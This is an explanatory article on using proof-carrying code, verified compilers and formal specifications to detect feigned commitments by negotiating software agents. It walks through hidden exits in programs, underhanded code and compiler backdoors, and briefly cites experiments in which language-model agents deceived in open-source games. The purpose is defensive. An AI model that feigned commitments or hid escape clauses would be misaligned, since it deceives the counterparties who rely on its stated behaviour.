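# Proof-carrying code and verified compilation as protection against feigned commitments

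## What is a feigned commitment, and why is reading the code not enough?

Proof-carrying code is a technique for trusting software from a stranger. The author sends the program with a formal proof that it has some stated property, and the recipient uses a small program to check the proof before relying on the software. George Necula and Peter Lee developed the idea in the 1990s. Machines run a translation of the source code that programmers write, and a verified compiler comes with a proof that the translation behaves as the source does. Both techniques come from research on reliable software, but they also bear on bargaining, because a negotiator can gain by showing that a program commits them to a course of action, and can cheat by showing a program that only seems to do so.

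Two software agents, A and B, must divide 100 between them. B makes an offer, and if A rejects it, both get nothing. A announces that its program rejects any offer that leaves A less than 70, and hands B the source code, the text that programmers write and read. A is the committer, the party that claims a program has bound it, and B is the counterparty, which must decide whether to believe the claim. If the claim is false, for instance because the program has a hidden way out, A has made a feigned commitment.

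B can concede, offering 70 and keeping 30, or it can call the bluff, for example by offering an even split. Suppose that an A that is not bound would take 50 rather than nothing. If B puts the probability that the program really binds A at p, offering the even split earns B 50 × (1 − p) on average, while conceding earns a certain 30. Conceding is better when p exceeds 0.4, so A can profit from a fake that B finds only moderately believable. An honest A can also lose, because if B puts p below 0.4, B offers 50, the program rejects the offer, and both get nothing.

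### Why tie your own hands?

When two sides bargain over a fixed sum, almost any division is better for both than no deal. Each side knows that the other could concede a little more, and nothing in the situation determines where the concessions stop. Thomas Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a party can set that point by visibly and permanently giving up its freedom to concede more.

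Schelling's example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house and wants to pay $16,000. Saying "no more than $16,000" persuades nobody. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than that. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. A seller who knows about the bet has the last chance to save the deal, and does best to take the $16,000. Schelling reasoned that true claims are easier to prove than false ones, so the buyer should make his claim true and then show the evidence.

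Schelling called the tactic a needless surrender of flexibility unless the other side can see and understand the commitment. The commitment must also be hard to undo, and the one in his own example may not be, because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences noted in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) that commitments that are easy to reverse win no large concessions. If both parties make irreversible commitments that clash, the result may be a harmful disagreement.

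A program seems well suited to making a commitment. Its code sets out in advance how it will respond, and if it runs without supervision, there is nobody to persuade to change that response. Schelling also observed that a party who backs down may expose the earlier commitment as a fraud and make the other side sceptical of the next one. That deterrent is probably weak between software agents that meet only once, so they have to rely more on evidence that the commitment is real.

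### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied commitment by program in an idealized setting. In *Program Equilibrium*, Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) imagined players who each give a program to a shared computer, which runs the programs and lets each one read the others as files.

Tennenholtz's main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player a, and mutual defection gives each d. If only one defects, the defector gets c and the other player gets b, with c > a > d > b. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get d, though both would prefer a. Tennenholtz's program compares the two submitted texts, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get a. If one player submits anything else, the other's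 program defects and the player who switched gets at most d, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called such a set of programs a program equilibrium. He also proved that programs of this kind can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. When the two sides divide 100, either can hold the other to zero by demanding everything, so the result covers every split, including 70 to 30.

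The field is now called open-source game theory. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) lists credible commitment, through inspection of an opponent's code, among the features these games have and ordinary games lack. Such a commitment is credible only if the player reading the code can tell what it does, and if the disclosed code is the code that runs.

Tennenholtz's set-up solves both problems. The shared computer runs the same files that the programs compare, although he noted that it need not be the authority that carries out the moves they select. An equality test also doesn't require a player to understand unfamiliar code, since a player who wrote a program knows what an identical copy contains. But the test is fragile, because a program that behaves identically fails if one character differs. It is also of little use to B, whose program has no reason to resemble A's, so B has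 to understand code written by somebody with opposed interests.

Later work mostly keeps the assumptions and states them explicitly. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) proved their results for agents that can fully see each other's true operating procedures. In their Python listings, every agent has a field containing a valid copy of its own source code, which its opponent reads. An agent could feign a commitment by putting something else in that field. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) used extreme mutual transparency to find the upper limit of cooperation, and wrote that the systems of the time could not achieve such transparency. More recently, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) covers both partial and full transparency. *Policy-Conditioned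 Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes credibility as a central challenge for agents that commit through source code, and cites experiments in which language-model agents playing such games both cooperated and deceived.

Whether A's machine runs the program A has shown B depends on the hardware and who controls it. Suppose for now that it does. Can B tell from reading the code whether the program has a way to break the commitment?

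### Why reading fails

The most obvious obstacle is length. The rule about 70 fits on one line, but a working negotiating agent also parses messages, keeps records, handles errors and calls other people's libraries, and code that lets it break the commitment could be in any of those parts. Even fairly small programs are hard to audit. In *Hack-a-Vote*, Bannet, Price and colleagues (2004) found that bugs were easy to insert into a demonstration voting machine of about 2,000 lines and hard to detect in an audit.

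A dishonest author also controls how the code looks. The Underhanded C Contest asks programmers for C code that passes visual inspection but secretly misbehaves. Earlier rounds had entrants miscount votes or skim money from financial transactions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* describes the 2015 round, whose theme was treaty inspection. Linus Åkesson's winning program could lead an inspector to take a fake warhead for a real one. The judging criteria included brevity, readability and how plausibly the author could pass the flaw off as an honest mistake, so a short, clear program may still be dishonest. A state with such a program could take credit for disarming while keeping its weapons, which is a feigned commitment on a larger scale than A's.

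The trick can depend on a single character. In 2003 an attacker tried to slip a back door into Linux through a line that had = where a reader would expect ==. In C, = assigns a value and == compares two values. In the same way, a line in A's program that appears to check whether an emergency override is on could switch it on.

B might test the program as well as read it. If the program always stopped and its only input were a whole-number offer from 0 to 100, B could settle the matter by trying all 101 offers. But a real agent also takes in messages, dates and the history of the talks, and a way out of the commitment might open only after three refusals in a row. David Wagner and Ka-Ping Yee planted a bug in Pvote, a voting program designed to be as easy to verify as possible. According to Wagner's account in Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013), they picked a bug that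 would go undetected in the trial votes that officials cast before an election. They told the reviewers to treat them as untrusted adversaries who might lie, but they also narrowed the search to 100 marked lines, which A does not do for B.

One convention from that review suggests a remedy. To save time, the authors promised to answer truthfully about anything the reviewers could conceivably verify mechanically or against an independent source. Such an answer is useful even from an adversary, because the listener does not have to trust the speaker.

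### What Rice's theorem rules out

B could leave the whole job to software that looks for flaws. Such software catches many of them, but all such tools have a limit. Henry Gordon Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, studied sets of whole numbers whose members a program can list one after another. He proved that if some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no general method can decide, for every listing program, whether its set has the property.

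Textbooks usually state the theorem in terms of functions. Number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let φₙ be the function that program n computes, undefined on any input that makes the program run forever. Let C be any collection that includes some of these functions but not all of them. Then no program can correctly decide, for every n, whether φₙ belongs to C. The theorem applies to what programs compute, not to their text. B can easily check whether a program's text contains the word "override", but would learn very little from it.

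The running example shows why the theorem holds. For any program M and input x, we can write a bargaining program T that accepts every offer of 70 or more. On a lower offer, T first runs M on x and accepts only if that run ends. So T accepts a low offer exactly when M stops on x. A tool that could decide, for every program, whether it ever accepts less than 70 could therefore also decide, for every M and x, whether M stops on x. Alan Turing's 1936 work established that no program can do that. A programmer could hide a concession in the same way, behind a calculation whose outcome the reader may have no way to predict.

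Rice showed that the limit remains even if correct answers are required only for programs that always stop. Very restricted languages, such as the loop-free one in Tennenholtz's paper, can escape the limit, but they exclude much of what people want programs to do.

A can still prove something about its own program. The theorem rules out a single method that works on all programs, but A only has to account for one, which it wrote itself. Rice remarked that special methods will exist for particular functions. If the program starts by comparing the offer with 70 and rejects anything smaller, A can prove in a couple of lines that it rejects offers below 70. A can also design the program to make the proof easier and avoid anything like T. B then only has to check A's proof, and treats the claim as unproved if A supplies none. Some honest committers will fail this test because they cannot find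 a proof, and B cannot tell them from the cheats.

### What a proof asks B to trust

A machine can check the argument only if every part of it is in a formal language. A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. Here it is the commitment property, a formal statement that for every offer x below 70, A's program replies "reject". A proof is a sequence of steps that starts from axioms, including rules for what each instruction of the programming language does, and ends with that property. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step follows the rules of the logic. People mostly write such proofs with software called a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle.

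Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Critch and colleagues describe a checker that takes an opponent's source code, a string that may or may not be a proof, and a hypothesis about the opponent, and returns true or false. Their search procedure generates every string up to k characters in alphabetical order and passes each one to the checker. With k = 10, it cannot establish that a program whose only instruction is "defect" will defect, because the proof is longer than 10 characters. They estimate that a billion characters, around 200,000 pages, would be ample, but the number of strings to try grows exponentially with their length. Practical tools search more efficiently, but B does not need to search at all if the committer sends the proof.

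Critch and colleagues describe an agent that follows roughly the rule B needs. It defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and they show that no opponent can exploit it. Their argument requires a sound checker, meaning one that never accepts a proof of a false statement, and the opponent's genuine source code. A similar version of B would concede 70 only if it had a proof that A's program rejects anything less.

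Those two conditions belong to the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. For B, this includes the proof checker and the hardware it runs on. It also includes A's compiler, since a compiler can insert a back door that appears nowhere in the source code, as Ken Thompson showed in 1984, and whatever assures B that the proved program is the one answering its offers. Further proofs can shrink this list. For example, with a proof that the compiler translates correctly, B no longer has to trust the translation.

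B can skip the code, but it still has to read the statement that A proved. A successful check shows only that the program satisfies that exact statement, which may be weaker than what A promised. If the statement covers only first-round offers below 70, A can still accept 50 in the second round, even with a flawless proof and a correct checker. The statement might also describe a function named "decide" when a different function sends the replies. B therefore has to read the statement and the definition of every term in it, including "offer" and "reject". For a promise as simple as A's, that might be a page, compared with thousands of lines of program. B could also write its own statement and ask A to prove that one.

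## How does a proof travel with a program?

In proof-carrying code, the recipient, B, states what must be proved before the program's author, A, proves anything, so A cannot substitute a weaker statement. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, designed the scheme for operating-system kernels. A kernel is the core of an operating system and has access to all of the machine's memory. Small programs run fastest inside it, but letting in a stranger's code is risky because one bad write can corrupt everything else.

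The recipient first publishes a policy that defines exactly what a program may do. The author sends machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor executes, with a proof that the code obeys that policy. The recipient works out from the code what needs proving and checks that the enclosed proof proves it. If it does, the recipient can run the code as often as it likes with no further checks. Because the proof is about machine code, the recipient doesn't have to trust the author's compiler or know which language the author wrote in.

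The method of tying a proof to a piece of code is the same whether an operating system runs code it has checked or A runs its own program on its own machine.

### What the recipient publishes

The policy contains a precondition, a statement that the recipient guarantees to be true whenever it starts the program. It also contains the axioms and rules that proofs may use, and a procedure for computing the verification condition, a logical formula whose truth implies that the program obeys the policy. The recipient can add a postcondition, which must be true when the program finishes. Necula and Lee imposed no postcondition in their experiments because they were concerned with how programs use memory. For B, the most important part would be the postcondition that if the offer was below 70, the reply is "reject".

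In Necula and Lee's example, an operating system keeps a table with one entry for each user's process. Each entry has two eight-byte words, a tag and a piece of data. A process may read both words of its own entry, but it may change the data only if the tag is not zero. To use its entry, a process installs a small program in the operating-system kernel. The kernel starts that program with the address of the process's entry in r0, one of the processor's registers (slots that hold the values it is working on). So the tag is at address r0 and the data is at r0 + 8.

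Write readable(x) and writable(x) for "the program may read (or write) address x", and mem(x) for the contents of that address. The precondition is then:

- r0 holds a valid 64-bit value;
- readable(r0) and readable(r0 + 8);
- if mem(r0) ≠ 0, then writable(r0 + 8).

It grants nothing else, so an author has no way to prove that a program may touch another process's entry.

### From machine code to a formula

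To compute the verification condition, the recipient starts at the program's last instruction and works backwards, using a method that Robert Floyd published in 1967. At each instruction it asks what must be true beforehand for the rest of the run to go well. Let Q be the condition that must hold after an instruction. The rules are:

| Instruction | What must be true before it |
|---|---|
| Load the word at address x into register r | readable(x), and Q with mem(x) in place of r |
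| Store register r at address x | writable(x), and Q with memory changed so that x contains r |
| Branch to line L if r = 0 | if r = 0, the condition for line L; if r ≠ 0, the condition for the next line |
| Add two values and put the sum in r | Q with the sum in place of r |
| Return | the postcondition |

Necula and Lee apply these rules to a seven-line program that adds 1 to the data word if the process may change it. The table below lists the program from the bottom up, which is the order of the calculation.

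| Line | Instruction | What must be true before it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Return | nothing |
| 6 | Store r0 at address r1 | writable(r1) |
| 5 | If r2 = 0, skip to line 7 | if r2 ≠ 0, writable(r1) |
| 4 | Add 1 to r0 | if r2 ≠ 0, writable(r1) |
| 3 | Load the word at r1 − 8 into r2 | readable(r1 − 8); if mem(r1 − 8) ≠ 0, writable(r1) |
| 2 | Load the word at r0 + 8 into r0 | readable(r0 + 8); readable(r1 − 8); if mem(r1 − 8) ≠ 0, writable(r1) |
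| 1 | Put r0 + 8 into r1 | readable(r0 + 8); readable(r0 + 8 − 8); if mem(r0 + 8 − 8) ≠ 0, writable(r0 + 8) |

The verification condition is that, for every value of the registers and every state of memory, the precondition implies the condition in the bottom row. The proof is short because r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0, so everything in that row is already in the precondition. Even this arithmetic needs a rule, because register values wrap around at 2⁶⁴. The equation holds only if r0 starts as a valid 64-bit value, so the precondition includes that requirement.

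Necula and Lee deliberately wrote the program in a roundabout way. It fetches the data before checking whether it may change them, reuses r0 for a second purpose, and reaches the tag by adding 8 to an address and then subtracting 8. Programmers and compilers reorder code like this for speed. This makes the code harder to read, but the calculation still works.

### Checking the proof by checking types

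The recipient now has a formula it computed itself and a proof from somebody it doesn't trust. To check the proof against the formula, Necula and Lee used the Edinburgh Logical Framework, or LF, a small language for writing down logics. Like many programming languages, LF gives every expression a type. A typechecker for an ordinary language rejects a program that multiplies a number by text, because the types do not fit.

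In LF, each formula has its own type, whose members are the proofs of that formula. A rule of logic becomes an operation on proofs. The rule for concluding "P and R", for example, takes a proof of P and a proof of R and returns a proof of "P and R". If the author supplies a proof of something else in either place, the types don't fit and the typechecker rejects the whole proof. To prove "if P then R", the author supplies a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of R. The recipient works out the type of the complete proof and accepts the proof only if its type is the one for the recipient's own verification condition.

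Necula (1997) proved in *Proof-Carrying Code* that this test is adequate. For the part of LF he used, proofs in the logic correspond one to one with LF expressions of the right type in a standard form, so any expression that passes represents a real proof. To use the same typechecker for another logic, the recipient only has to change the list of operations.

Necula and Lee's typechecker was about five pages of C and took 1.4 milliseconds for the table program. They noted that a programmer who distrusts the public version can easily write another. This would help B, which should not rely on a checker that A supplied. B would still depend on the policy's axioms and on the procedure that computes the formula, and a mistake in either could lead B to accept a bad program.

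### What the guarantee covers

The safety theorem connects the verification condition to what the program does. Necula and Lee described the processor, a DEC Alpha, as an abstract machine that tests every load and store against the policy and gets stuck, with no next step, if a test fails. The theorem says that if the verification condition has a proof and the precondition holds when the program starts, then in every state the program reaches, either it has arrived at a return instruction and the postcondition holds, or it can take another step. The program therefore never fails a test, so a real processor can run it without the tests. The abstract machine leaves out caches, timing and interrupts, so the theorem covers a real processor only as far as the two behave the same in every other respect.

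The theorem does not guarantee that the program ever finishes. A program in an endless loop can always take another step, so it satisfies the theorem whatever the postcondition is. A bargaining program that looped forever on every low offer would therefore pass B's check without ever accepting 50 or sending a rejection.

The table program cannot do this, because all its branches go forward and each step brings it closer to the end. The simple backward calculation also requires that all branches go forward. If a program jumps back to an earlier line, the conditions before and after the loop depend on each other. Necula's 1997 paper handles loops by requiring the program's author to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the start of the loop.

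His example adds up the numbers in a list. The invariant is that one register holds a well-formed list, the part still to add, and another holds an integer, the running total. The verification condition requires that the invariant is true when the program first reaches the loop, that each pass through the loop keeps it true, and that the postcondition follows from it when the loop ends. The recipient doesn't have to trust the invariant. If it is false, the verification condition is false too, and if it is true but too weak, the author can't finish the proof.

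Finding invariants is difficult to automate. Necula and Lee had to write them by hand for a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum for network traffic, and they called this the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically. Checking the proof took 3.6 milliseconds, and the routine ran twice as fast as the standard C version.

### Why tampering does not help

Suppose somebody deletes line 5 of the table program, the test of the tag, after its author has proved the program safe. The formula the recipient computes now requires writable(r0 + 8) unconditionally. The precondition allows writing only when the tag is not zero, so the old proof doesn't prove this formula and nobody can construct a new proof that does. If somebody alters the proof instead, it either breaks a rule of the logic or proves a different formula from the one the recipient computed.

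Some changes to the program still pass the check. If line 4 adds 2 instead of 1, the verification condition stays the same, because it does not include the value that the program stores. The old proof remains valid and the program still accesses only the memory it is allowed to, but it now stores a different value. Necula and Lee called such changes harmless, and under their policy they are. Whether they would be harmless to B depends on the postcondition. If B checked only that A's program used memory properly, A could change 70 to 50 and keep the same proof.

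A dishonest author has no more power over the check than someone who tampers with the code in transit. In a later textbook chapter, also titled *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula wrote that the recipient must establish that the proof follows the agreed rules, concerns the policy the recipient wants to enforce, and matches the actual code. Since the recipient computes the formula from its own policy and the code it received, A gains nothing by sending a flawless proof about some other program.

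A digital signature offers much less. It shows who produced a program, but as Necula and Lee observed, an author can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one. Signatures are useful between parties who trust each other. B doubts the program because it already knows that the program comes from A.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested whether the scheme was practical by applying it to packet filters, small programs that check each packet of data arriving from a network and decide whether to pass it to an application. They run very often, so speed matters, and they usually run inside the operating-system kernel, so safety matters too. The policy allowed a filter to read only the packet and a small scratch area and to write only to the scratch area. It also required all branches to go forward, which ensured that every filter finished.

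The researchers wrote four filters by hand in assembly language, a readable form of machine code. In the table, IP, ARP and TCP are network protocols, and the size includes the proof.

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size in bytes | Time to check, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
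| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

When no human help was needed, generating a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking it.

Necula and Lee then timed the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University. The usual method at the time, the BSD Packet Filter, was about ten times slower than the proof-carrying filters. It interprets a filter written in a restricted language, carrying out one instruction at a time and checking each memory access. The proof-carrying filters also ran about 25% faster than filters protected by software fault isolation, a form of sandboxing that inserts checks around a program's memory operations. The sandboxed filters were slower even though they enforced a looser rule, which allowed a filter to read beyond the end of a packet.

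Checking the proof adds a delay at the start. The TCP filter ran fast enough to make up for this delay after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, and after 28,000 compared with the sandbox. At the network's rate of about 1,000 packets a second, that took roughly one second and half a minute, respectively.

B has little interest in the speed of A's program, but a proof also gives B assurance that an interpreter or a sandbox can't. Those block a forbidden action when the program attempts it, and only the party that runs the program can install them. B doesn't run A's program, so it can't install either. A proof covers every run in advance, and anyone who has the code can check it.

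The experiment was much simpler than checking a negotiating agent would be. The filters were tiny and had no loops. The policy did not cover whether they picked the right packets, so a filter that rejected everything would have passed. Necula and Lee also warned that proofs can grow exponentially with the length of a program, especially one with many conditional branches in a row. This is because the branch rule can copy the condition for the rest of the program into both alternatives, so ten successive tests could produce about a thousand copies. None of their examples had this problem, and they found that invariants could limit it by dividing a program into separate pieces.

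They described their theorem prover as a toy. When it got stuck, a person had to help, usually by adding a new axiom about arithmetic. Necula admitted in 1997 that they had chosen their axioms a bit haphazardly, adding more as the need arose. A recipient has to accept every axiom a proof uses, so it should be wary of a list that grows to suit the proof's author.

### Compilers that write the proof

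In 1998 the two researchers extended the scheme to mobile agents, programs that travel to another party's machine and run there. Besides memory safety, the policies now covered which data an agent could read and limited the resources it could use. A limit on the number of instructions an agent could execute, for example, would rule out endless loops.

Necula doubted in 1997 that proving finished machine code safe would work for programs of realistic size, and suggested that the compiler produce the proof as it translated. *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler* (Necula and Lee, 1998) describes such a system, called Touchstone. Its compiler translates a safe subset of C into assembly language for the Alpha and annotates each loop with an invariant and the registers that the loop changes. Its certifier then computes the verification condition, searches for a proof and checks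 it. It produces either a proof that the code uses memory and data types correctly or a counterexample that points to a possible violation.

One example program adds up an array, a numbered sequence of values. A conservative compiler would insert a test before each read to check that the position lies inside the array. Touchstone leaves these tests out and still produces a proof that the code is safe. The invariant guarantees that the position is never negative, and the loop continues only while the position is less than the array's length, so every read falls inside the array. For many programs, the resulting code matched the speed of fully optimized code from two standard compilers or came within 15% of it.

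The compiler and the theorem prover can contain errors without endangering the recipient, because the certifier rejects any unsafe code that results. Only the proof checker and the procedure that computes the formula have to be correct, and both are much simpler than the compiler and prover. Necula and Lee argued that checking the result of each translation is easier than proving a compiler correct. But Touchstone checks only that the translated program is still safe, not that it does the same thing as the source.

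Later systems were larger. Necula's textbook chapter describes one for Java with about 150 proof rules. In foundational proof-carrying code, the recipient trusts as little as possible and the author has to send a much more detailed proof. *Type-Preserving Compilation for Large-Scale Optimizing Object-Oriented Compilers* (Condit, Chen and colleagues, 2008) describes a complex optimizing compiler that uses a related method to keep its output checkable.

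A compiler like Touchstone could produce only part of the proof A needs. It can automatically prove that A's program never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, which assures B that the program has no hidden exits that work by corrupting memory. But it derives its proofs from the types in the source code, and those types don't specify that the program rejects offers below 70, so A would have to supply that part of the proof.

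Some recent work applies the idea to AI agents. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue, 2025) describes a prototype in which agents repair data pipelines, subject to correctness checks inspired by proof-carrying code. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes attaching the evidence to an agent's actions rather than to its code. The recipient fixes a policy, and the agent sends each proposed action with a short certificate that the action complies. The recipient can check the certificate without repeating the agent's computation or seeing its private data.

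This approach works well when the recipient wants to block actions that break the policy, but in bargaining, B would be glad to see A break its commitment. If A's program accepted 50 without a certificate, B would take the deal. To make B concede, A has to show in advance that its program will never accept 50, which requires a proof about the program.

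## What must be proved about a bargaining program?

A claims that its program rejects any offer that leaves A less than 70. To turn the claim into a formula, let x be the amount that an offer leaves for A, and let h be the history, meaning every message the two sides have exchanged so far, in order. A's program takes a history and a new offer and returns a reply. The commitment property is then:

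*For every history h and every offer x, if x < 70, then reply(h, x) = "reject".*

The words "every history" rule out exits that become available only later in the talks, such as after three refusals or on receipt of a password. The formula makes no exception for dates, errors or instructions from A's owner, so a program that makes one does not satisfy it.

### An honest program and a feigned one

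The honest program below runs once for each offer. It counts the rounds but never uses the count. B computes the verification condition from the last line upwards, as in Necula and Lee's scheme. The postcondition, which must hold at every return, is that the reply is "reject" if x < 70.

| Line | Instruction | What must be true before it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Return | if x < 70, reply = reject |
| 5 | Set reply to "reject" | if x < 70, reject = reject |
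| 4 | Return | if x < 70, reply = reject |
| 3 | Set reply to "accept" | if x < 70, accept = reject |
| 2 | If x < 70, skip to line 5 | if x < 70, reject = reject; if x ≥ 70 and x < 70, accept = reject |
| 1 | Add 1 to round | the same as for line 2 |

The verification condition is that the bottom row holds for every x and every value of the counter. Its first half is true because anything equals itself. Its second half is true because no number is both at least 70 and less than 70, so the requirement that "accept" equal "reject" never applies. This completes the proof, which covers every round because the counter doesn't appear in the condition.

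The feigned version has one extra instruction after line 1: if round = 10, skip to the line that sets the reply to "accept". Its verification condition is that, for every x and every starting value of round:

- if round + 1 = 10 and x < 70, then accept = reject;
- if round + 1 ≠ 10, then both halves of the honest program's condition hold.

When round = 9 and x = 40, the first line requires "accept" to equal "reject", which is false. One such case makes the whole formula false, and a sound proof checker accepts no proof of a false formula. B only has to notice that A has sent no valid proof, and can do this without thinking of round 10 or an offer of 40.

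An honest A with a bug in its program would want to know about that case. Verification tools often supply such a case, as Antonino, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) note in *Specification is Law*, a paper on smart contracts (programs that a blockchain stores and runs).

A could still try to get the feigned program accepted by asking B to assume a precondition. If B assumed that round is always below 9 when the program starts, the formula would no longer cover the bad case and the proof would succeed. B should therefore assume only what it knows to be true. Antonino and colleagues dropped preconditions from their specifications because anyone can send a public contract any well-formed request.

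### Programs that remember

The honest program has the number 70 written into it. A more realistic one might store its limit in memory and reject offers below the current value. The second half of the verification condition then becomes "if x ≥ limit and x < 70, accept = reject". This is false when the limit is 50 and the offer is 60, so A can't prove it without further information about the limit.

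A needs the invariant that the limit is always at least 70. Then any offer that reaches the limit also reaches 70, and the bad case cannot arise. To establish the invariant, A must prove that the program sets the limit to at least 70 when it starts and that no message lowers it below 70. The reasoning is the same as for a loop, with each message counting as one pass. The proof fails if the program contains an administrative command that can set the limit to 50, even if nobody has ever used the command. The tool that Antonino and colleagues used, solc-verify, checks smart contracts in this way. The contract's creation must establish the invariant, and every public function must preserve it.

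A commitment property must cover histories in which one message interrupts the handling of another, which are easy to overlook. In one example, a toy wallet sends a customer's money before reducing the customer's recorded balance. If the customer is a program, it can request another withdrawal before the first has finished, while the record still shows the full balance, and repeat this until the wallet is empty. Solc-verify caught this bug in the toy wallet. Attackers used a similar one to take about $53 million from a fund called the DAO.

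Even when a proof is correct, the statement it proves can contain a loophole. For example, a program that rejects 50 and then itself proposes an even split satisfies A's formula. B can close the loophole by requiring a proof that no deal giving A less than 70 ever takes effect, whoever proposes it.

### Refusals, promises and threats

A refusal is a commitment that something will never happen, which is called a safety property in computer science. A negotiator's promise to pay or threat to punish is a commitment that something eventually will happen, which is called a liveness property. Computer scientists prove the two kinds of property differently.

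*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard definitions. It represents a run of a program as an endless sequence of states. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of such runs.

- P is a safety property if every run that violates P reaches a point after which no continuation could satisfy P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies P.

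A's promise to refuse 50 is a safety property, because once A's program has accepted 50, nothing it does later can undo the breach. A promise to pay B 20 at some time after the deal is different. However long B has waited, the money may still come, so B can never point to a moment when A broke its word. A threat such as "if B offers less than 70, A will report B to the regulator" has the same structure as the promise to pay, because the low offer must eventually lead to the report.

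The difference matters most when a program fails. A program that crashes, runs out of memory or loops forever still keeps a commitment to refuse, but not a promise to pay. A therefore has much more to prove about a promise than about a refusal.

Invariants are enough to prove safety. Alpern and Schneider explain that proving liveness requires a well-foundedness argument, which usually means finding a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. Suppose A's program pays the 20 in instalments of 1 and keeps the amount still due in a variable called owed. If owed starts at 20 and each pass through the loop lowers it by 1, the loop ends after 20 passes with the debt paid.

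That argument assumes that every payment goes through. If A's account is empty and the program simply tries again, the amount owed stops falling and the proof fails. A must also prove that the account always holds at least as much as the program still owes, which requires that nobody else, including A's owner, can withdraw the money. On Ethereum, the blockchain that Antonino and colleagues study, somebody also has to pay a fee each time the program runs.

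Verifying a payment program does not necessarily show that it will pay. Solc-verify checks only partial correctness, meaning that if a function finishes without aborting, its result is right. A withdrawal function that aborted every time would therefore pass, even though no customer could ever get any money out. Total correctness also requires that the program finish without aborting.

A deadline helps B a little. "A pays within a day" is a safety property under the 1985 definition, because any failure happens at an identifiable moment. B then knows when to complain, but A still has to prove that its program will pay before the deadline.

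Threats bring another difficulty because B has a reason to obstruct them. If A plans to punish B by seizing a deposit, the proof must hold whatever B does beforehand, including trying to withdraw the deposit.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. A's commitment has a liveness part too. B concedes because it expects the program to accept 70, but a program that rejected every offer would also satisfy the commitment property, and B would concede and still get nothing. B may be content to rely on A's self-interest, since A wants the 70. If B is worried about bugs, it can ask for a proof that the program always finishes and accepts any offer of 70 or more. For the six-line program above, which has no loops, the proof takes a couple of extra lines.

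### Commitments that survive an update

We have assumed so far that the program stays the same throughout the talks. If A can replace it partway through, a proof about the original version doesn't cover offers made by the replacement.

Ethereum does not let anyone change a smart contract's code after its creation, which makes smart contracts look like a natural solution. But this also prevents developers from fixing bugs, so they use a workaround called the proxy pattern. Users deal with a fixed contract that forwards their requests to a second one, and the maintainers can change which second contract it uses. Antonino and colleagues object that this lets maintainers alter a contract's behaviour almost arbitrarily and with little oversight. A counterparty who checked only that the first contract was unchangeable would not notice that the maintainers could still change how it behaves.

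A could prove that no message ever changes the forwarding address, but then it could never repair a mistake. Antonino and colleagues propose a more flexible scheme that allows code changes under a permanent specification. A service they call the trusted deployer records a specification when it creates a contract. The contract's creator may later submit new code, but the deployer installs it only after verifying that it meets the original specification. Anyone can query the deployer to find out which specification a contract satisfies. Under this scheme, A could fix a bug or make its program cheaper to run, but could never install a version that accepts 50.

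The 2022 paper reports promising results from a prototype tested on contracts for two widely used token standards. Verification needs more computation than an Ethereum block allows, so the deployer runs outside the blockchain and B has to trust it. The paper assumes that the deployer is honest, though the team was working on a version protected by secure hardware. If a negotiating agent runs on A's own computer, no such deployer controls which program runs, and a proof about one program cannot stop A from running another.

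### Auctions with proofs attached

The closest precedents for a proved commitment come from auctions. An auctioneer announces rules and often advises bidders on how to behave under them, and bidders must decide whether to believe the advice.

In a Vickrey auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The usual advice is to bid what the item is worth to you. Let v be that value and s the highest bid from anyone else. If you bid v, you win whenever s is lower and gain v − s. Bidding higher changes the result only if s falls between v and your bid, and then you win at a loss. Bidding lower changes the result only if s falls between your bid and v, and then you miss a gain. So bidding v is a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as any other whatever your rivals do.

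*A Proof-Carrying Code Approach to Certificate Auction Mechanisms* (Bai, Tadjouddine and colleagues, 2013) proposed that auctioneers publish their rules together with a proof of such advice, written for the proof assistant Coq. A buyer's software agent downloads the rules and the proof, along with a proof checker supplied by the auctioneer, and checks the proof before deciding whether to bid. The researchers did this for Vickrey auctions and for English auctions, in which bidders openly raise the price. They wrote the proofs by hand, case by case, with an automatic Coq procedure for the arithmetic, but checking them needs no human help. If an auctioneer attaches the Vickrey proof to an auction in which winners pay their own bid, the checker finds that the proof does not match the rules.

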